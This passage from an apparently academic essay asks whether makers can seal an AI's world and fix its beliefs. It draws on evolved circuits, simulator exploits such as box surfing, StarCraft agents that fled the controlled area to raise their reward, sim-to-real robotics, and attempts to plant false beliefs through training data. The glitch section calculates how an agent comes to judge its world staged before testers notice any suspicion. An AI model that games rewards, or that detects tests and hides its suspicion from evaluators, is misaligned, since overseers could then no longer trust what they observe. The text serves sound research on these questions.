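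Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if it has enough memory and computing power, its experience stays broad enough, and its feedback is informative and stays in line with what the observer wants. One of his examples is a closed system for mathematics, with an agent that writes proofs, a program that checks them, a list of statements to prove, and a growing store of lemmas (minor results useful in later proofs). The agent earns a point for each newly proved statement on the list. The observer waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found as of 2024. Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty, because a program can check the answers. In other fields, the feedback has to come from a stand-in for the observer's judgement, which the makers must build before they close the system and can't correct afterwards.

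Schaul reports no experiment, and Heylighen could fairly say that a Go board isn't a rich world. Chalmers's reply requires a much richer one, including a simulated culture, and he doesn't say where the makers would get that culture. They could copy it from human books and films, but then the system would be learning about the outside world from material its makers had mostly not read or watched. Or they could let the agents develop their own culture, but then nobody would have chosen its contents. Heylighen's objection does suggest that the richer a sealed world is, the less its makers are likely to know about what is in it, though it doesn't show that a sealed system must be unintelligent.

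### Circuits that made use of the laboratory

A computer is also a physical object in a room, and some experiments with electronic circuits have shown how much can get in from the room. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an attempt to produce a circuit without designing it. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic units, called cells, whose functions and connections software can change. The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use up to 100 cells but no clock. A cell passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second, and a cycle of the tones lasts roughly 100,000 times as long, so many people thought the task was impossible.

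The search worked like breeding. A string of 1,800 bits set the function and connections of all the cells. Thompson's program generated 50 random strings, loaded each in turn into the real chip, and fed it ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency. It then computed a score:

score ∝ |k₁ Σ v(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ v(10 kHz)|

Here v is the output voltage added up over one burst, and each sum covers five bursts. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. The program kept the best string and made the other 49 by recombining strings, favoring high scorers, and changing an average of 2.7 bits in each. After two or three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to tell the tones apart perfectly.

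To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them severely damaged performance, even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had meant the cells to do logic with 0s and 1s, but the search selected for a voltage on one pin, so any physical effect that improved that voltage could be selected.

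The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range the chip had been exposed to during the experiment, but its output began to flicker when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb near the chip or opened all the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Someone who knew only his tones and scoring rule could therefore have estimated how warm the chip had been by examining the circuit. By the definition above, the system was not sealed against temperature.

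*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about such experiments, gives a stronger version, in which the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson measured a milder effect when he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip. Its score fell by about 7 per cent, and a different circuit from the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, on a modern FPGA and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful repeat of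 Thompson's tone experiment on the same family of chips.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a more dramatic leak. Layzell wanted an oscillator that would produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Ten of the twenty runs succeeded. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently by amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. These signals happened to be steady enough over the two thousandths of a second in which the equipment took its samples. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial. The scoring rule had encouraged this by rewarding strong output even if it was only noise. Without that reward, the search had never got started.

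In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits came to depend on the oscilloscope measuring them and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Chalmers worried that observing a world lets information out, but here the observer's instrument had become part of the system it was measuring. Even with a high-quality power supply and extensive filtering of the mains, some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

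The experimenters' diagram of the equipment showed no way for a radio signal to get in. A seal blocks the channels someone has listed, and that list depends on how they describe the system. A description in terms of transistors and switches can be correct and still leave out the soldering iron. Whether a system is sealed therefore depends on the level of description, and the same limitation applies to premise 1.

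These circuits had no beliefs about PCs or anything else. Information got in, and the search kept it because it raised the score. Only a learner that can represent its surroundings could turn such a faint signal into a belief about them, and nobody has shown that ten transistors can do this.

### Why software is easier to seal

Bird and Layzell also argued that a simulation can't, in practice, produce a new kind of sensor, because its programmer has to specify in advance how the environment can affect an agent and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant. That should reassure the makers of simulated worlds, since a circuit in a simulated laboratory can't pick up a PC's radio signals unless someone has programmed radio. When the experimenters simulated the evolved oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions didn't oscillate.

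Digital computers add further protection. Engineers design them so that a program gives the same results in a warm room as in a cold one, the kind of constraint Thompson had deliberately dropped. If the learner is only software, almost nothing in its physical surroundings matters.

Software has lower levels of its own, however. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) concerns neural networks built entirely from linear layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. In exact arithmetic, a stack of such layers can do no more than a single layer. But computers round their numbers, and rounding is not linear. OpenAI searched for parameters that exploit the rounding and found networks that performed nonlinear computations. These networks learned nothing about the room, because rounding follows fixed rules, but a mathematician who had seen only the design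 would have wrongly concluded that they could perform only linear computations.

A software agent's physical surroundings can affect what it learns only if the software reads some physical quantity, most obviously the time on the computer's clock. Suppose an environment shows the agent the real time and runs more slowly whenever other people are using the same servers. The agent could learn when those people go home, although nobody programmed working hours into the environment. Designers can remove the agent's access to the clock, which is far easier than shielding a circuit from every radio signal. A robot with a camera is much harder to seal, because the camera is useful only if it captures the robot's surroundings.

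Thompson proposed that influences nobody can block should be varied instead. He planned to test each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only a circuit that worked in all these conditions would score well. Makers of a simulation could likewise run it at random speeds, so that its speed no longer revealed how busy the servers were. But designers can vary only the influences they have thought of, and hardly anyone would have thought of the soldering iron on the next bench.

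## Simulated environments and real sensors

The makers of a simulated world can remove its clock and close every other gap they know of, so that an agent learns only from their software. Even then, they have written the rules but not the agent's experiences, much as chess has written rules but nobody has listed all the games they allow.

Simulated worlds for robots usually run on a physics engine, a program that calculates how solid objects move, slide and collide. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used one called MuJoCo to run games of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. Two teams of agents shared a playground that had walls, as well as ramps and boxes they could move and lock in place. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and seekers for finding them. Nobody gave either team a strategy, but through competition they developed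 six in turn, each of which forced the other team to adapt. For example, hiders learned to block the entrances to a room with boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

The researchers had hoped for this sort of thing, but they hadn't expected some of the agents' other discoveries, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells in a collection of surprising results. The first version of the playground had no edge, so hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it for ever. After the researchers fenced the playground in, hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would go through the fence and out of the game. Seekers found that they could stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because agents moved by applying a force to themselves and could do so without touching the ground.

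Box surfing worked as reliably as gravity in that playground, though boxes don't carry people across a real floor. On Chalmers's account of simulated worlds, an agent that expected a box to carry it was right about its world where its makers were wrong. Premise 1 was true of these agents, since everything they learned from came from software their makers had chosen, but the makers didn't know everything the software allowed. They found the quirks by watching agents use them, so they would probably have missed any that an agent had learned but had no use for.

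Jakob Foerster described a stranger case to Dharna and colleagues. His team was training agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them, at which point the game's own AI took over and fought competently. The agents' rewards rose, and the team assumed they were learning to fight. The edge of the controlled area existed only because of the experiment, so the agents had learned a regularity of the experiment itself, though presumably without any idea that there was one.

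### The gap between simulation and reality

Engineers train robots in simulation because practice there costs little and damages no hardware. The robot must later apply that training in the real world, where joints stick and cables stretch. A physics engine only approximates these effects, so a robot that was skilful in simulation may be useless outside it.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on computer-generated pictures of a Rubik's Cube to estimate the cube's orientation. Its estimates were off by 3.95 degrees on new generated pictures and by 128.83 degrees on photographs of a real cube. Two orientations picked at random differ by about 126 degrees on average, so the network's estimates from photographs were about as inaccurate as random guesses.

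The usual remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers stop trying to perfect the simulation and vary it so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. If λ is the list of the simulator's settings, such as the brightness of a lamp or the weight of a cube, the program draws each setting at random from a range:

λ_i ~ U(φ_i^L, φ_i^H)

U means that every value between the lower limit φ_i^L and the upper limit φ_i^H is equally likely. When the team randomised the lighting, materials and camera positions, the error rose to 6.52 degrees on generated pictures and fell to 7.81 degrees on photographs. The network could no longer rely on one shade of red and presumably had to use features that stayed the same across pictures.

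### How a robot hand worked out its physics

The same team used domain randomisation to teach a five-fingered robot hand to solve the cube. An ordinary program calculated which faces to turn. The policy, a network that chooses the hand's actions, had to make the turns by moving 20 joints without dropping the cube.

The team let another program set the ranges. It began with a single simulation, which the team had calibrated against measurements of the real hand. From time to time it tested the policy with one setting at the edge of its range, such as the heaviest cube so far. For an upper limit, the rule was:

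φ_i^H ← φ_i^H + Δ if p̄ ≥ t_H

φ_i^H ← φ_i^H − Δ if p̄ ≤ t_L

Here p̄ is the policy's average score in those tests, t_H and t_L are the thresholds for a good and a bad result, and Δ is a small step. The range grew whenever the policy performed well at its edge. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8), the cube's width between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres, and its mass between 36 and 158 grams. Over several months the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

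The team then ran ten trials on the real hand, with a scramble that takes 43 successful moves to solve. The best policy averaged 26.8 moves, got at least halfway in six trials and finished in two. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the policy had to use cameras for the angles, it never finished.

A simpler task, turning a plain block to requested positions up to 50 times in a row, allows a fairer comparison of methods. A policy trained with ranges that people had picked averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. Another, trained for the same time with automatic ranges, averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The real-hand averages are rough, since each comes from ten trials, but they show that a score in simulation may be a poor guide to performance outside it.

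A policy trained like this can't have a fixed belief about gravity or the size of the cube, because no single value stayed true for long. Its parameters don't change during a trial, but it has a memory, a set of numbers that it carries from each moment to the next. An ideal reasoner would use such a memory to keep updating the odds of each possible physics by Bayes' rule:

p(λ | h) ∝ p(h | λ) p(λ)

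Here h is everything that has happened in the trial so far, and p(λ) is how often the settings λ came up in training. The policy behaved as if it did something similar, though nobody programmed it to. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took longest. Later flips took about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory after the tenth flip, the next flip was slow again. When they suddenly changed the physics instead, the policy also slowed down, and it failed more often than after the wipe, probably because it was still acting on estimates that were right before the change.

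Akkaya and colleagues also trained probes on the memory, like the ones that recovered the Othello board from a network's activations. At the start of a trial, a probe was no better than chance at predicting whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Within about ten seconds of handling, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Predictions of the cube's mass were right only 50 to 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because mass matters less than size when turning a face.

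So the policy did come to believe, in the behavioural sense, that it was holding a large cube, and it got that belief from the cube. Its makers had chosen only which sizes to prepare it for. They could have made it treat every object as heavy by training it with gravity fixed at 14, but it would then probably have fumbled real objects. Makers who want a robot to work have to let its beliefs about how things move depend on the real world.

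Randomisation should also make the move from simulation to reality hard to detect, since a real cube's properties fall within the randomised ranges. However, it can vary only the settings that the simulator has. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), engineers working on a four-legged robot in 2018 found that randomising the physics wasn't enough, and they first had to improve their model of its motors. No choice of weight or friction will correct a simulated motor that responds in the wrong way.

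Engineers still use the method. *ADEPT* (2026) varies the stiffness and damping of a simulated robot's joints from half to twice their normal values, and widens the ranges as the success rate rises. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports an average success rate of 78.2 per cent on six real tasks that need dexterous fingers, with a gap of 8.3 per cent between simulation and reality. A foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model, guides its randomisation, so the designers no longer set the range of simulated worlds alone.

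A robot has little time to work out the physics before it must catch an object. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a catching policy on a set of simulated variants at once (ten, for example), so that each movement had to suit several possible outcomes. The policy then worked on a real robot without further training, and it can act well without determining which physics applies.

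### Simulators that learn from recordings

Simulators can also draw heavily on the real world. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software that turns real robots and their surroundings into simulations. A learned simulator goes further, replacing hand-written physics with a network trained on recordings. The network predicts the next picture from the earlier ones and the agent's latest action. Each prediction becomes input for the next, producing a world the agent can act in. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that no game engine runs in the background.

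In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built an early learned simulator of the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs. Dharna and colleagues quote their account of an agent that trained only in the simulator. It learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing, and if a fireball began to form, the agent's movements put it out. Fireballs in the real game can't be put out this way. A programmer can find a bug in MuJoCo by reading the code, but this error came from a neural network's parameters, so there was no faulty line of code to find.

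Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used the same approach for Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a world of blocks. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned to generate the game from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players. Its agent learned to imitate the players, then practised inside the generated game without playing the real one. In 1,000 tests of an hour each in the real game, it obtained a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of tests, an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and a diamond in 0.7 per cent. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, but no earlier agent had got one without practising in the game itself.

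An agent trained like this is likely to learn the simulator's errors. People who played in Dreamer 4's simulated Minecraft could complete 14 of 16 set tasks, but the simulator kept track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in a player's inventory sometimes changed. A chest that has been out of sight for ten seconds may therefore look different when it comes back into view. An agent that expected this would predict the simulator correctly but be wrong about the real game.

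The choice of recordings also affects how the generated world works. Hafner and colleagues selected clips of successful play to teach their agent what to do, but they didn't use that selection to teach the simulator how the game works, because that would have made success too likely in the generated world.

Simulators for real robots already have this fault. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) started from recordings of a robot arm picking up a cup and putting it down. They altered the arm's movements, ran the altered versions on the real arm, and noted which ones failed. Then they had a learned simulator predict the results. When trained only on successful demonstrations, the simulator generated something closer to success for 90 per cent of the movements that had failed. Adding the altered runs to its training data reduced this to 33 per cent. But in one set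 of simulated tasks, the share of successful movements that the simulator wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31 to 38 per cent after this change.

Xu and colleagues note that if the training data shows only one action in each situation, a network can fit the data without learning what a different action would have done. An agent that practised in the world this network simulates could learn that a loose grip is good enough. *WoVR* (2026) gives an example of a grasp that succeeds in the generated pictures but fails on the real robot, and *WorldFailBench* (2026) reports substantial gaps in how seven such simulators reproduce robots' failures.

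Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced in October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*), turns a written description or a picture into a world that the user can explore and change by typing. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, such worlds could be used to train agents, and the company is trying them out for robotics. So far, continuous interaction lasts about a minute, during which objects may change or disappear. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, relays a viewer's report that a motorcyclist in one demonstration acquires a helmet, although the written description specified that he wore none. The report is anecdotal, but if it is accurate, the generated scene contradicted one of the few details the user had specified.

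A user can request a crowded railway platform in one sentence, but details such as the passengers' coats and the way people stand when a train is late have to come from the model's training data. Hafner and colleagues note that the previous version, Genie 3, learned from varied real video as well as games. An agent that trains in such a world, unlike one that trains in a hand-built world of coloured cubes, can therefore learn a good deal about human beings, which Chalmers's inward barrier was supposed to prevent.

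### Cameras and microphones

The makers of a learned simulator can at least choose its recordings in advance, but nobody composes what a live camera supplies. A modest camera taking 20 colour pictures a second at 640 by 360 pixels delivers nearly 14 million numbers a second. In a little over five hours, it would deliver as many numbers as Talkie's training text had tokens, though with far more repetition.

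Makers can point the camera at a workbench, but it will also record the daylight on the bench, which changes with the hour and the weather. A microphone next to it may pick up the hum of the electricity supply, which alternates 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America, so a system could learn which continent it was on from a recording of an empty room. Unlike the evolved circuits, a modern robot's network can represent much of what its sensors record.

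Designers gain more control by filtering what a sensor passes on than by choosing where to aim it. OpenAI's cube-turning robot hand was strictly filtered, since its policy received no images. A separate network turned the images from three cameras into estimates of the cube's position and orientation, and the policy received 54 numbers, 12.5 times a second. The designers had defined all 54, and none gave the cube's size. Yet in the simulated trials, where the researchers knew each cube's size, their probes could recover it from the policy's memory, because a large cube moves differently between the fingers. Designers who define every input may therefore still be unable to list all the information it carries. On the real hand, the same 54 numbers would also have carried some evidence of the rubber glove that the researchers put on it and the toy giraffe they poked it with. The policy had trained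 with neither, but it still turned the cube.

Delaying the video works for a system that only watches, since its makers can hold back a day's footage until they have looked through it. It works badly for a robot, which can measure the delay if it moves its arm and sees the arm move two seconds later. The robot may also knock something over before it sees the movement.

Premise 1 is that everything a system learns from comes from its makers. This is literally true of a text model like Talkie as long as it has no tools and no outside users, although its makers supplied other people's writing. It is truest of an agent that trains in a hand-written simulator, where even the quirks come from software the makers chose. If the simulator was built from recordings by machine learning, the agent is in much the same position as the text model, because its makers supplied material they didn't compose.

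Premise 1 fails for a robot as soon as its sensors are on. The parameters of a robot trained in simulation may contain only what its makers supplied, but once the robot is in use, its sensors add information from the room to its memory. If the makers continue to train it on what it records, that information enters the parameters too. They could restore the premise by replacing the camera's pictures with generated ones, but then the robot could pick up a real cup only if the pictures matched the room, and the makers would need a camera to make them match.

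## Whether the data fixes what a system believes

Data alone can't fix what a system believes. Premise 2 is that the data and the learning method together fix it. The argument needs this premise even where premise 1 holds, as it does for an agent in a hand-written simulator.

Any finite body of data fits many accounts of the world. Philosophers call this underdetermination. For example, an agent might live for 1,000 days in a simulated valley and see the sun rise every morning over a hill it has never climbed. Its experience would fit the account that there is more land behind the hill, but it would fit equally well the account that the simulation ends at the hilltop, or that the sun won't rise on day 1,001. The agent could rule out some accounts by climbing the hill, but there would always be others that agree about everything it has seen and disagree about the rest.

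A learner that expects anything of day 1,001 must therefore favour some accounts before it has data that distinguishes between them. These advance preferences are its prior. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) recalls the basic "no free lunch" lesson of machine learning, that every learning method relies on assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

### Bayes's rule and the simplicity prior

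Bayes's rule, which an ideal reasoner in the robot hand's position would use to work out its physics, can also compare whole accounts of the world. Let H₁ and H₂ be two accounts and D the data. P(H) is the prior probability of an account, P(D | H) is how likely the account makes the data, and P(H | D) is the probability of the account once the data is in. Then

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

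The first 1,000 days are equally likely under all the accounts of the valley, so the ratio in the first bracket is 1. The agent should therefore give the accounts the same odds on the thousandth day as it did on the first.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to serve for any subject whatever. Write each account as a computer program that generates the observations, let L(H) be the program's length in bits, and give the account the weight

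w(H) = 2^(−L(H))

A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the learner gives more weight to short programs but never rules out a long one.

No computer can carry out this scheme exactly, a difficulty that Sterkenburg traces to an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, the program runs the predictor and outputs a bit to which the predictor assigned a probability of at most one half. No computable method can therefore learn every computable pattern. The makers of a sealed world could generate such a sequence for their agent, since they have a copy of its software. This would keep the agent permanently confused, which is a kind of influence, but it would not make the agent believe a story they chose.

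Real neural networks resemble Solomonoff's scheme only loosely, since no training program lists accounts of the world and counts their bits. But *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's parameters small, a common practice in training, already acts as a strong prior for simple programs. Other researchers use a built-in preference for simplicity to explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly, errors included, can still do well on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds a gap in that explanation. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains much even in Solomonoff's own theory, where success in the long run is guaranteed because every computable account starts with some weight, however small.

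### How six glitches could change an agent's mind

An agent in a simulated town might weigh a plain account, in which the town is as it seems, against a staged account, in which somebody built the town and is running it. Suppose the staged account takes 20 more bits to write down because it has to describe the builders as well as the town. Then the prior odds of the staged account relative to the plain one are 2⁻²⁰, or about one to a million.

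One day a lamp-post vanishes and reappears a metre to the left. The plain account can allow for this, since the agent may have misremembered where the lamp-post was, but suppose it makes such an event 32 times less likely than the staged account does. As 32 is 2⁵, the glitch costs the plain account 5 extra bits. After k glitches of this kind, the odds of staged to plain are

2^(5k − 20)

| Glitches | Odds of staged to plain |
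|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 |
| 6 | 1,024 to 1 |

The probability the agent gives the staged account rises from about 3 per cent after three glitches to about 97 per cent after five. A tester who looked for signs of suspicion after the third glitch would probably find none.

The calculation assumes that each glitch surprises the agent anew. If the same lamp-post jumps every Tuesday, the agent can add a law about lamp-posts to the plain account. The law adds complexity only once, and later jumps are then unsurprising. Seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek games could likewise treat box surfing as part of how boxes behave. Makers should therefore worry more about six different faults than about one fault that occurs six times.

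Days without a glitch are also evidence, and they favour the plain account. If the staged account predicts a glitch every 100 days on average and the plain account predicts one every 3,200, each quiet day shifts the evidence about 0.014 bits toward the plain account. It therefore takes roughly 356 quiet days to cancel one glitch.

The figure of 20 bits is invented, and no correct figure exists, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Sterkenburg points out that changing the language can alter the probabilities by any factor for a given sequence of observations. An agent trained among coloured cubes might need a long description to express the idea of a staged world, while a model trained on human writing may need only a very short one, because that writing includes film sets, fire drills and flight simulators. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares claims that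 real physics is simpler than a game world, which would remove much of the plain account's advantage.

A low prior delays the discovery but can't prevent it. Sterkenburg proves that a learner that weighs accounts in this way never falls further behind any one of them, in total bits of prediction error, than

−log₂ w(H)

If the agent in the town starts with a weight of about 2⁻²⁰ on the town being staged, it can lose at most about 20 bits over its whole life compared with an agent that knew this from the start. Only a starting weight of exactly zero would make the agent immune to evidence that the town is staged.

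### Choosing a learning method without knowing what it favours

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that the makers also choose the learning method, and so choose the prior. If the makers raised the penalty on the staged account from 20 bits to 200, the two accounts would be level after 40 glitches instead of four.

The trouble is that no training program has a setting for this cost. Makers choose the number of layers, the way to cut data into tokens and the size of each training step, and the network's preferences result from all of these in ways that nobody can yet calculate in advance. The networks that learned planetary motion are a good example. When Liu and colleagues examined the one that Vafa's team had trained, with its 7,000 bins for each coordinate, they found that its internal map of space was distorted, so that a circular orbit broke up into four clouds of points. In small experiments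 of their own, with simple waves instead of planets, the error in the map followed a formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

In this formula, V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. A designer who chose 7,000 bins might not expect that number to help determine whether a network could represent distance, and hence gravity.

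Liu and colleagues also say they were surprised to find that whether a network learns Kepler's theory or Newton's depends on how many past positions it can use. Now that this result is published, other people can choose between the two deliberately, so makers can gain control by experiment. But the team knew both theories beforehand and could train a probe for each. Makers who want to know how strongly their method favours "this world is as it seems" would need a comparable test for that belief, and for every other belief they care about.

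### Whether learners favour the truth or only consistency

If training favours simple accounts, it might also favour true ones, since errors tend to be messy. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on contradictory mathematics. The main training set had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

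In one version, the errors were random. A solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11, for example, when the answer is 2x + 15. In the other version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as

a(b + c) = ab + c

where the correct result is ab + ac. Right and wrong solutions were equally common and looked alike, so a model could not tell them apart by frequency or style.

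Krestnikov then measured how much probability each trained model gave to the correct solution, as a share of what it gave to that solution and all the wrong ones the error-making program could have written:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false_i)]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent against random errors and 48.8 per cent against the consistent false rule. The second figure is slightly below 50 mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and the models assign higher probability to shorter text. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored 54.5 to 56.8 per cent against random errors on new problems, and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent against the consistent rule.

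The models showed a modest preference for truth over random errors, but not over systematic ones. In the main experiment, models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for truth even when the errors were random. This result is hard to interpret because the smallest models assigned considerable probability to wrong answers they had not been trained on.

The effect looked much larger in the first version of this work, which compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. By that measure, the 86-million-parameter models preferred the correct solution to a random error in 87.4 per cent of cases. But a model can win such comparisons without preferring truth. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the other half are divided equally among ten different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution 50 per cent and each error 5 per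 cent, so the correct solution wins every comparison. Krestnikov withdrew three claims after discovering this, including the claim that models resist a false system more strongly the longer its description is. The withdrawal makes the remaining result more believable, and the mistake shows how easily a measurement can make a learner look truthful.

Two further experiments complicate the contrast between truth and consistency. In one, each wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus one of ten fixed numbers, chosen according to a digit visible in the problem. The models could learn this pattern, and in those with 474 million parameters the correct share fell to 43.4 per cent, from 54.9 per cent with random errors. It is unclear whether these models had moved towards the false system or had only become less sure of the true one. In the other experiment, a single false rule made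 only the first multiplication in each solution wrong, and the correct solutions kept a small advantage (55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters). Consistent falsehoods therefore do not all do equally well, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

These results are mostly encouraging for makers who want to plant a false picture. Makers also control how often each claim appears, and frequency was decisive when the errors were consistent. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs, and at 80 per cent they preferred it in 90 per cent. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Random errors were less effective. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still got 36.1 per cent of the probability, though it made up only 20 per cent of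 the training data.

The method also worked on ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no preference for the original.

However, the false rule was easy to teach in these experiments because nothing else in the training data contradicted it. If a is 2 and b and c are both 1, the rule makes 2 × 2 equal to 3. A developer who wanted a model to believe this, and also to know about shopping, carpentry and chess, would have to alter a great many receipts, floor plans and chessboards. Any left unaltered would be evidence against the rule. It is easier to keep training data consistent with a false rule in a narrow subject than with a false claim that bears on everything else. This may be why developers who plant false claims through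 training documents have the most trouble with the least plausible ones.

A mixture of true and false text can also teach a model to distinguish between them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that this happens because true sentences tend to appear near other true sentences, and false ones near false, so a model that can tell which kind of passage it is reading will predict the next sentence better. The researchers tested this on the language model Llama 3 8B by having it complete statements about which language somebody speaks. As they expected, its predictions depended on whether the preceding sentences were false. A maker who mixes invented documents with genuine ones may therefore train the model to keep two sets of facts and use whichever suits the document it is reading.

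A model may learn to track only what sounds true, not what is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which models first saw claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. As pre-training went on, the models switched back and forth between following what was true and following what merely sounded true. The same data and training method could therefore produce a model that follows truth or one that follows plausibility, depending on when its makers stopped training.

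### What an agent must get right in order to succeed

A language model that learns only from text can repeat a false rule indefinitely without consequence, but an agent that acts on one will eventually fail at something. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this idea.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action. The next state may depend partly on chance:

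P_ss′(a) = the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′

These probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions to choose from, and always sees which state it is in. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

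The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. It follows that someone who sees only what the agent chooses to do can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

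|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √[2 P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The agent's choices therefore contain a predictive model of its environment, however the agent was built or trained. The model must become more accurate as the agent succeeds more often or handles longer goals.

The proof uses a series of choices between two goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and the agent will push it ten times. The agent can aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. When r is 6, a perfect agent chooses "more than 6", which has a 65 per cent chance. When r is 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a 62 per cent chance. An onlooker who knows nothing about the door can tell from the switch that it opens about seven times in ten. More pushes give a finer estimate, and an imperfect agent's switching point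 is less exact but can still be detected. For the same door, with δ at 0.1 and goals up to depth 101, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 7 percentage points.

Richens and colleagues also tried this on a simulated agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error as long as the agent did well on average.

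The theorem has limits that matter for controlling an agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent pursuing only immediate results needn't have a model at all. The first theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single task, so it is compatible with Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's finding that agents can balance a pole while predicting their world badly. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, with the same δ and depth as before, the agent could act as if it never happened, or as if it were more than five times as common as it is. Glitches are rare events, so a very capable agent might know nothing about them. The first theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan or could report it.

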